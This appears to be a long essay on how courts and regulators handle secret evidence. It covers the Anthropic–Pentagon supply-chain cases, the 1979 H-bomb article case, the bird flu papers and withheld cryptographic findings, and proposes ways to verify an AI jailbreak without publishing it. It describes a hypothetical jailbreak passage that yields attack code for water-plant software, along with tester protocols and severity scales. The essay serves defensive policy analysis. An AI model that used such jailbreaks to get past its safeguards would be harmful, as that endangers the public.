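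Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty explains why the Pentagon might want another supplier, which Judge Lin had left it free to choose, but not why it had to label Anthropic a potential saboteur.

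### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In its other lawsuit, Anthropic asked the judges in March to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They refused on 8 April in an order, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), without ruling on who was right. They accepted that the company would probably lose money it could never recover, but thought it would be worse for a court to tell the military which AI supplier to use during an armed conflict.

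A halted developer that asked for emergency relief would face the same comparison. It might do somewhat better, because a halt also harms third parties, such as the hospital in the invented case. But if officials said that the model was helping attackers reach water plants, few judges would lift the halt before hearing the evidence.

On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Under section 3252, the risk must be that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic had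 "noble intentions" but held that no bad motive was necessary. In his reading, Anthropic manipulates what Claude does by training it to refuse certain tasks.

Judge Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the other verbs in the definition include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

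Her reading of the statute seems better. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any of them could count as a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, the other member of the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits the technology of Anthropic's competitors, and a similar argument failed against Bank Mellat. The majority's best answer is that Anthropic was the supplier that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

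### The same facts in two courts

The judges mostly agreed about what had happened. Two earlier incidents mattered to both courts. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

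| Fact | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't change a model after delivery | This removes the main risk in the memorandum | The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic trains them |
| Claude refused some requests from government users | The agency had the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly on a fix | Anthropic's restrictions can block work that officials want done |
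| An executive questioned a military use | Anthropic took no action and told the Pentagon it had no objection | The Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would perform |
| Hegseth chose total exclusion | Nothing showed that he had considered milder measures | He could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every use |
| Officials attacked Anthropic's public statements | This was direct evidence of retaliation | Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term |

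The two courts needed different amounts of evidence because they applied different definitions. Judge Lin looked for some reason to believe that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and found none. Judge Katsas needed only a risk that Claude would not do what the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic's published policies were nearly enough to prove that. He wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

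A law on halting AI models would raise the same issue. Anthropic believes that no company can yet block every narrow jailbreak. If that is right, a regulator that had to prove only that someone could get past a model's safeguards could halt almost any model. A developer could then read all the evidence against it and still have no useful answer. If the regulator had to prove that a jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, the tests on rival models and the developer's reply would matter.

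The courts also differed on deference, the weight judges give to officials' expertise. Judge Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon considerable deference on national security, but she still expected officials to point to a reason for suspecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that it does "not lightly override" the department's judgments on such matters, and in September it let Hegseth treat uncertainty about Claude as a ground for excluding it. Under that approach, disclosing the government's case doesn't by itself ensure that anyone tests it, because a court may still uphold a weak prediction.

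### Whether a later hearing was enough

The 2018 law requires the Pentagon to warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The Secretary can postpone these steps if he determines that there is an "urgent national security interest", but he must then give notice as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on 4 March and received the supporting material on 19 March, ten days after it sued. It replied, and the Pentagon confirmed its decision on 3 June.

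The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake Hegseth made in using the exception was harmless, because Anthropic had since replied without success and could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The court therefore did not need to decide whether he had used the exception properly. It also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond afterwards.

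Five weeks earlier, the same court had refused to presume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference. The majority could distinguish the two cases on the grounds that Anthropic did eventually reply and did not change the Pentagon's mind. But this is weak evidence that an earlier reply would have failed. By 19 March, Hegseth had told the public that his decision was final and was defending it in two courts. Officials are probably much easier to persuade before they have committed themselves. However, the Pentagon dropped its claim about remote access when Anthropic corrected it but kept the designation, which suggests that the mistake was not decisive.

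The urgency is hard to see, since the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. An armed conflict was under way, and a commander who doubts a tool has reason to want it removed soon, but sending Anthropic four pages and waiting a few days for a reply would have taken only a small part of the 180 days.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that Hegseth had justified the urgency in "a single conclusory sentence". Anthropic also argued that the ruling gave an American company less protection than the court had given alleged foreign terrorist organisations, a reference to the cases that began with the National Council of Resistance of Iran. That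 comparison is fair on notice before the decision, but Anthropic got to read the Pentagon's reasons in full, which the PMOI never did.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, only the designation under the 2018 law stands, not the one under section 3252. If the full court rehears the case, it may have to say how much an official must write down to justify acting before explaining, which a developer halted within a day would also need to know.

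## The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers

Governments that withheld evidence about the PMOI or Yassin Kadi usually did so to protect a source or an ally's confidence, and a stranger could not have built anything with the files. But in two disputes over publishing science, the content itself was dangerous, as it is with a jailbreak. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two journals leave key details out of papers on bird flu.

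### An article that was secret from birth

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses, and he never held a security clearance. He thought official secrecy kept Americans from debating nuclear weapons, and he tried to work out the hydrogen bomb's central secret from libraries, interviews and government-approved visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, agreed to publish his article.

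On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details, according to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials replied that much of it was "restricted data" and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March and got a temporary order blocking publication the next day.

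Ordinary classification probably wouldn't have covered Morland's article, for the same reason it wouldn't cover the private tester's passage. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because a private citizen's work can be secret from the moment he writes it down. No similar law covers jailbreaks.

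### Secret affidavits and cleared lawyers

The court heard the case partly in public and partly in private. Both sides relied on affidavits (sworn written statements), and the government classified the most important ones. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances so they could attend the private hearing, but they could not tell their clients what they heard. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements that barred them from publishing.

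This was better for the magazine than a British special advocate would have been, because the lawyers who saw the secret evidence were its own. They also had help from Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory who already had a clearance and opposed censoring the article. He was the only person on the magazine's side with direct knowledge of how to design these weapons. But the arrangement also separated the lawyers from their clients, which was one of Ouseley's objections to confidentiality rings. Morland and the editors learned only from the appeals court that their lawyers had given up the right to a fast appeal. The clearance rules may not have caused that misunderstanding, but they probably made it more likely.

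Warren decided the case on written evidence, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested that he appoint an expert panel to advise him on how dangerous the article was. He declined because he thought a panel would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts" on both sides. On 26 March he instead offered mediation by two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, chosen from names the parties put forward, with a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearances and would have ten days to try to agree on what to cut. The magazine's lawyer answered that the editors would not compromise on press freedom, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then granted the injunction.

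Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". The same disparity exists between mistakenly halting an AI model and publishing a dangerous prompt. But the argument would justify suppressing almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. It needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is, and the experts disagreed about that.

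### What was already public

The magazine argued that a diligent reader could find everything in the article elsewhere. Theodore Postol, who worked at the Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia entry. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the article's main ideas were not in the public literature. The government added that it didn't matter if scattered pieces were public, because the harm came from putting them together. Warren largely accepted this, and thought Morland had needed real skill to tell the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.

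Kidder believed that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, and began writing to him in April. Some of the letters were classified, so Bethe could read them only at government sites. One important document reached him without a label, and he didn't realise it was the one Kidder meant. Morland (2002), who published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*, learned of them only 20 years after the case.

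Kidder and Bethe nevertheless found the source of their disagreement within six weeks. They agreed on what each published article contained. Kidder assumed that a country that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would assign capable physicists, who would find all the articles and read them side by side. Bethe was not sure that anyone dangerous had done so. He pointed out that the French, despite their excellent scientists, had needed about ten years to get from their first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Kidder replied that if the secret was as vital as cabinet secretaries had sworn, the government could not also assume that other countries would search for it amateurishly.

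Kidder seems to have had the better of this exchange. In a final handwritten note, Bethe still disagreed with him about the French but wrote that he was right about two of the published items. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years. Bethe may have conceded less, since the letter he was answering made only narrow points about those items.

The letters also cast doubt on Warren's reason for refusing a panel. Two experts who disagreed completely had narrowed their dispute to one question by letter, and Bethe wrote that they might have reached some "middle ground" if there had been no lawsuit. Neither side submitted the letters to the court. A panel asked a narrow question, such as what a competent team could learn from these articles, might have been more useful to Warren than more affidavits. For a jailbreak, the equivalent question is whether weaker models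 already give the same help, which should be easier to settle because a tester can run those models.

### Publication elsewhere

In the spring a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. In June Warren ruled that the mistake did not make the information public and kept the injunction in place.

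The case ended because of a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who was not a party to it and who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On 27 August he wrote to a senator with his own account of the bomb, compiled from public sources, and he sent copies to several newspapers. The government got an order against one of them, Berkeley's student paper, but another, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. The historian Wellerstein writes in *From classified to commonplace* that officials backed down when it looked as if they might lose. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the information had still been secret, or whether a "born secret" rule can stop a magazine from publishing.

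The injunction kept the article out of print for just over six months. It stopped the people it named from publishing, but it did not stop others from doing the same research, and the publicity gave them a reason to try.

### How arguing about a secret reveals it

To stop the article, the government had to persuade a judge that Morland was right. On its own, the article was a guess by a man with little scientific training, so a foreign weapons laboratory would have had little reason to trust it. Then a government expert, Jack Rosengren, stated in an unclassified affidavit that it described the basic design concepts of American hydrogen bombs. Kidder complained to Bethe that affidavits like this had validated the article for the whole world. He also thought Rosengren had exaggerated, and one of Morland's illustrations was more likely to mislead a bomb designer than to help. Scientists at Argonne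 made a similar complaint in a letter to Senator John Glenn, and the Department of Energy classified the letter.

Bethe agreed that the publicity might interest other countries in hydrogen bombs. But he asked whether the government should let anyone print a major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder answered that the government should fight only to protect information it could show was both major and secret, and let the rest be published without comment. That is good advice, though officials may have only a few days to decide and may not know until they are in court whether they can prove something is secret.

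The defence's evidence could be dangerous too. To prove that information is public, lawyers have to collect scattered sources and explain how they fit together, and the result may be a better guide than any single source. Kidder's first letter to Bethe mostly discussed published articles, yet it remained classified until 2001.

Denials can also reveal a secret, because someone who can get wrong guesses denied will eventually be left with the right one. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the radio network MPR (1979) that the injunction barred him from confirming or denying other published material, because his answers could give clues to what was in the article. Hansen had understood this before he wrote to the senator. He ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified.

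The lawsuit even helped Morland improve the article. A month after the article appeared, he published a correction that drew on Hansen's letter, the Los Alamos report and other material he had gathered during the case.

A regulator could make the same mistake with a jailbreak. Suppose a dozen texts appear on a forum, each supposedly the tester's 200-word passage, and the regulator asks the site to remove one of them. Everyone then knows which one is real. If the model is still running, the request reveals little, because anyone can try all twelve in a few minutes. But if the regulator has switched the model off, the request may be the best evidence strangers have. It would be safer to ask the site to remove all twelve or none, and to argue about which one is genuine in a private hearing with the developer present.

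### Bird flu: publishing the result without the method

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that other fields, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce "means of destruction that ought not be published". In 2011 the US government faced that problem with research on the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it through contact with birds, but Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

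The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the findings but omit details that would let someone copy the work. The public would still learn that H5N1 could start a pandemic among humans. This is close to the layered approach to the tester's report.

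The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in countries where the virus was common. Nobody found a workable way to do it. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (March 2012) still described a "pressing need" for controlled access and said that many of the obstacles were legal. Controlled access would have required someone to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and then to stop hundreds of scientists from passing on a few pages of text. Far fewer people usually need the details of a jailbreak, starting with the developer.

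The board reconsidered on 29 and 30 March. By then both teams had revised their papers and clarified some of their data at a World Health Organization meeting. The board met in closed session, questioned the authors, and considered unpublished data on the virus's spread and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

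| Question about Fouchier's revised paper | The 12 | The 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Apparently not, since the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, since they seemed to be both |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and it might distract from more important natural mutations |
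| What about other countries? | Withholding it could damage cooperation against flu | Cooperation matters, but the full benefits were unlikely to come soon |

The members had the same paper and had met its authors, but they still disagreed about what the virus could do. Their dispute, like the one over Fable 5, was about how much harm a finding made possible. An experiment could in principle have settled the question about the virus, but running it would have been dangerous, whereas testing how much a jailbreak lets a model do is far less risky.

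It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to the new data and how much to the lack of any system for controlled access. The majority cited both the reduced danger and the harm of not sharing. The board handled disclosure much better than Lutnick's department did in 2026. Within weeks, it published the vote and both sides' reasons, in text that would not help anyone make a virus. Outsiders could see exactly where the experts disagreed without reading the papers or the classified briefing.

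*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012, about six months after the board had advised against printing the details. The board could not compel anyone, but its advice delayed the details for about as long as Warren's injunction had delayed Morland's article.

### The Dutch export licence

The row in America surprised the Dutch government. Many officials in The Hague wanted to block the paper but had no law that allowed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to EU export controls on goods and know-how with civilian and military uses. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the health minister told parliament in March 2012 that Fouchier would need a permit to send the details outside the European Union. Lutnick used export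 law in much the same way 14 years later.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, saying he was "convinced we do not need one", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He argued that his work fell under the rules' exemption for basic scientific research, but he faced up to six years in prison if he was wrong. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April after taking the NSABB's new advice into account, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation's letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012).

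The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that scientists don't need a licence to publish, and lost in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding who was right. The court held that the centre had no case because it had already received the licence, so the lower court should never have heard the claim.

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people concluded that the licence rule still applied, and that a scientist who objects must now go to court before applying for a licence. That could take years, and few researchers can wait that long when they have a paper to publish. In his slides, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), van der Bruggen complained of a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for such licences.

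The US government dropped its suit against *The Progressive* before an appeals court could rule. Similarly, Lutnick withdrew his order a week after Legion sued. By backing down early, a government can avoid a ruling on its powers and use them again later. A law on halting AI models could prevent this by letting a court finish the case after the regulator lifts the halt.

The Dutch Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a different remedy, a small permanent board that could advise scientists on security from the planning stage. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent, because both were part of the government. CAISI is part of the US government, so it also lacks independence in judging jailbreaks.

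### What six months bought

Both cases offer good evidence that holding back publication achieved little. Hansen worked out his own account of the bomb without seeing Morland's article. Wellerstein notes that after Morland's article was published, no new country built a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. He argues that the real obstacles were materials, trained people and experience with simpler atomic bombs. If free publication did so little harm, six months of censorship can't have prevented much. The bird flu research was also likely to spread, since two laboratories had reached similar results with what the NSABB called "well-known techniques", and the board expected others to try more such experiments.

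There is a case for delaying publication even if the secret will eventually get out. Warren accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb, but thought the time it took them could still matter a great deal. Bethe granted that building one took far more than an idea, but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defence for as long as feasible. The principle is sound, but in 1979 nobody was building a second line of defence that would be ready by September.

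People made better use of the delay in 2012. The researchers clarified their data, and the US government issued a policy for spotting dangerous research early in a project instead of when a paper is ready to print. Neither step protected anyone from a virus, though. Health agencies could not use details they had not received, so the delay hindered them as well as any attackers. It also did nothing to prevent laboratory accidents, which soon became the bigger worry. After several incidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government paused new funding for some of this research.

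Delay therefore seems most useful when only the people who can build a defence know the secret. A jailbreak against a model that runs on its developer's servers fits that description much better than a bomb design or a virus. Anthropic had a new classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, so a six-month delay would be generous for a flaw of that kind. Other developers might need longer if the passage works on their models too. Waiting may not help at all for models with public weights, because nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

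## Proving that a finding is real without publishing it

People can use a delay to protect themselves only if they believe in a danger they can't examine. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to believe in such a danger. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Nobody has halted a model over these findings, but a regulator that wanted to halt one over a jailbreak it couldn't publish would have the same trouble being believed.

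### Who vouched for the weaknesses

The companies have a stake in being believed, since such a discovery advertises their models' abilities. They wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the NSA, citing disclosures by AI companies, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

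The clearest confirmation from outside the United States came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It is unclear whether British cryptographers had checked the mathematics. If they had simply accepted the NSA's judgment, the British statement added no independent evidence.

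The companies' own plans are better evidence. They are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Doing that just to support a false alarm would be expensive. But the British agency kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

None of this told the public how bad the weaknesses were. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the flaws weaken or completely break them. Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. People online guessed that banks were days or weeks from being exposed, and Bitcoin plunged. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) quote a US official assuring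 the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

Naming the algorithm would show other researchers where to look, which is a good reason to withhold the name. The case for not saying whether the attack needs a quantum computer is weaker. If it needs a large one, which nobody has built, saying so would have prevented much of the alarm and given an attacker only a modest hint.

### What outsiders could do with the lattice papers

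Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published unrelated results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. According to the assessment, the main result is a new quantum attack that would become important if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way. Against the current standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, and older attacks need far fewer. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could. NIST, which wrote the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

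Anyone who doubts CIRG's estimate can read the papers and make their own. But Anthropic could publish the papers because the attack is far from practical, so their publication doesn't show that it should have published the other weaknesses too.

CIRG's private preview is easier to copy. Anthropic sent the results to several of the panel's members two weeks before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI could likewise show the secret weaknesses to cryptographers outside government, under a confidentiality agreement, and let them publish one page under their own names on how serious the weaknesses are. The joint statement mentions no such review.

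### Reproduction in a secure setting

Some findings are much easier to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier cryptographic work by Anthropic, contrasts two attacks. One broke a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in a few hours, so anyone with the code could run it and watch it recover keys. The other was a subtle speedup against the AES cipher, which nobody could confirm by running it. A computer can check a formal proof of such a speedup, but an expert still has to check that the theorem matches the researchers' claim.

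An attacker with a full break can prove it without handing over any code. An outsider supplies a public key, and the attacker returns a signature that only the key's owner should be able to make. Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this if the weaknesses they found only somewhat reduce the theoretical amount of computation an attack needs. Doing it would also reveal which algorithm is affected.

A tester can check a jailbreak, like the HAWK attack, by running it. In the invented case, the regulator could ask a tester from neither side to repeat the finding on an isolated network. The developer would have to supply the same version of the model with the same filters and settings, because a failure on a later version would show only that something had changed. The tester might send 50 hacking requests with and without the 200-word passage, repeating each several times because a model's answers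 vary. If the model also answers the requests without the passage, the passage is not what got past the safeguards. The tester would also need to run the resulting code against a copy of the water-plant software, because attack code can look expert and still not work.

CNAS wants government testers to reproduce each jailbreak and variants of it, and to try them on other companies' models. Variants are worth the extra work because a developer can easily block one exact text and miss a reworded one. CNAS also wants the same officials to authorise what the public is told.

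Reproducing a finding proves that it is real for one version of a model under stated conditions. It can't show whether criminals already have the passage or how much the passage adds to what they could already do.

### Comparison with what attackers already have

A tester measures what a jailbreak adds by giving the same task to weaker models and ordinary hacking tools. In the notes to its draft severity scale, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would be serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing.

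The comparison covers only the tasks the tester chose, so the Fable 5 re-tests did not settle the government's other worry. A tester should therefore make the tasks harder until the weaker models fail, then check whether the jailbroken model still succeeds.

The regulator also has to decide which tools count as already available to attackers. Suppose the same jailbreak makes three rival models write the same attack code. Each developer could truthfully say that its model gives attackers nothing they can't get from the other two, and all three models would pass. She could avoid this by not counting any tool that provides the dangerous help only because of that jailbreak.

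Testing a model on a rival's servers leaves the requests in that company's logs. A tester can avoid this by using models with public weights, which she can run on her own machines. These models also make a fairer baseline, since no developer can withdraw them.

### A published hash

A regulator could halt a model first and find its evidence later, or rewrite its report after hearing the developer's defence. A hash, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, guards against both. The SHA-256 method produces a 64-character fingerprint from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

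The regulator would seal its report and print the report's hash in the order that halts the model. A judge or an expert who opened the report months later could recalculate the hash and confirm that the report was the same document. The Pentagon may not have had a finished report to hash when Hegseth made his announcement in February, because Michael's memorandum on Anthropic is dated after it.

Publishing a file's hash proves that the file existed by that day, but not that its contents are true or complete. A regulator could also publish hashes of several contradictory reports and later reveal the most convenient one, so an order to halt a model should include a single hash that covers everything the regulator relied on.

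A hash can also leak the secret if the file is short. Suppose again that a dozen texts are circulating on a forum, each supposedly the tester's passage. If the regulator has published a hash of the passage alone, anyone can hash all twelve and see which one matches. Someone could find a three-word request like the one that got past Fable's safeguards even more easily, by trying millions of phrases. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the hash, and keeping that string with the sealed report, prevents this.

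The regulator should also state exactly what it hashed. Google researchers published hashes of some secret files in a March 2026 paper and different hashes in a later version. They explained that they had switched from a processed form of the data to the original files; without that explanation, the change would have looked like tampering.

### A zero-knowledge proof of a real attack

Those secret files were part of a more ambitious attempt to prove a finding without publishing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the version Google used, someone runs a public checking program on a secret input and publishes a short proof that the program ran and accepted the input. The security company Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. A reader can verify that the answer was 5 but can't learn whether the numbers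 were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's researchers found a less resource-intensive way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They had published earlier work of this kind in full, but in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) they withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. They worried that resource estimates without evidence would look unscientific and could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they published the estimates with zero-knowledge proofs, which let others verify a claim without seeing the evidence behind it.

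One of the proofs covers the following statement. Google has a circuit that uses at most 1,175 logical qubits (units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. On 9,024 test inputs, the circuit correctly performed point addition, the most expensive step in the attack. Google could not choose easy tests, because the checking program generated them from the circuit itself. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

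$$(1-0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

which is practically zero.

The full attack repeats this step 28 times. Including the known number of extra gates needed to look up numbers in a table, the total is about 81 million Toffoli gates, within the 90 million that Google announced. Readers have to rely on the paper's formula for this last calculation, but it uses standard methods. The proof doesn't cover Google's more alarming estimate that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes, which depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

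The proof could be trusted only if the checking program was correct. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how its researcher Keegan Ryan had forged a proof of a better result. One bug let him use Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let him erase qubits in a way that quantum circuits can't. Google's software accepted his proof of an absurd circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the code, so a regulator that used such a proof would have to publish its checking program too.

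The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which contains circuits that need similar resources to Google's. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated him. Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google had already published the key idea in a paper on another algorithm, and that Schrottenloher had "put two and two together".

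Gidney now thinks "we should just publish openly". Announcing a result but keeping it secret draws others to the problem, as Bostrom had warned, and tells criminals whom to threaten. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that other scientists also can't build on a hidden method. Gidney's conclusion seems right for an attack that needs a machine nobody has, but a working jailbreak is dangerous as soon as it appears. His warning about attention also matters less to a regulator, because switching off a popular model attracts attention whether or not anyone publishes a proof.

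A zero-knowledge proof of the tester's passage is probably out of reach for now. The checking program would have to run an entire large model, so the proof would take an enormous amount of computation. The program would also need the model's weights, which only the developer has, and would have to determine without human help whether an answer was dangerous. The sample attack code is a better candidate. The checking program could simulate a water-plant controller and confirm that a secret input makes it open a valve it should keep shut. Researchers had proposed such proofs for software flaws before Google's paper, but according to Babbush and colleagues, they had mostly demonstrated them on flaws that were already public.

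### Two ways to rate severity

Once a tester has shown that a jailbreak works, someone still has to decide how serious it is. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, and it covers only hacking. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It scores 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to sort good output from bad.
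- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The score assumes that the attacker already has the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

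The scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and other open flaws that make the jailbreak worse.

CNAS's proposal covers every kind of danger and rates each finding in four ways. Universality runs from one prompt, through many prompts in one field, to many fields. Depth runs from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to long tasks the model carries out by itself. Unlocks measures how dangerous the released material is, from harmless or easily available to severe and otherwise out of reach. Diffusion runs from one sophisticated team, through less skilled groups that share methods, to a technique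 and finally a working prompt that anyone can read. CNAS doesn't add up the ratings. Officials would use them to choose a response, from a patch, through identity checks on users, to cutting off public access.

The table applies both proposals to the tester's passage.

| Fact about the passage | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| It yields working attack code that criminals could not get elsewhere | Capability gain: at or near the top | Unlocks: top |
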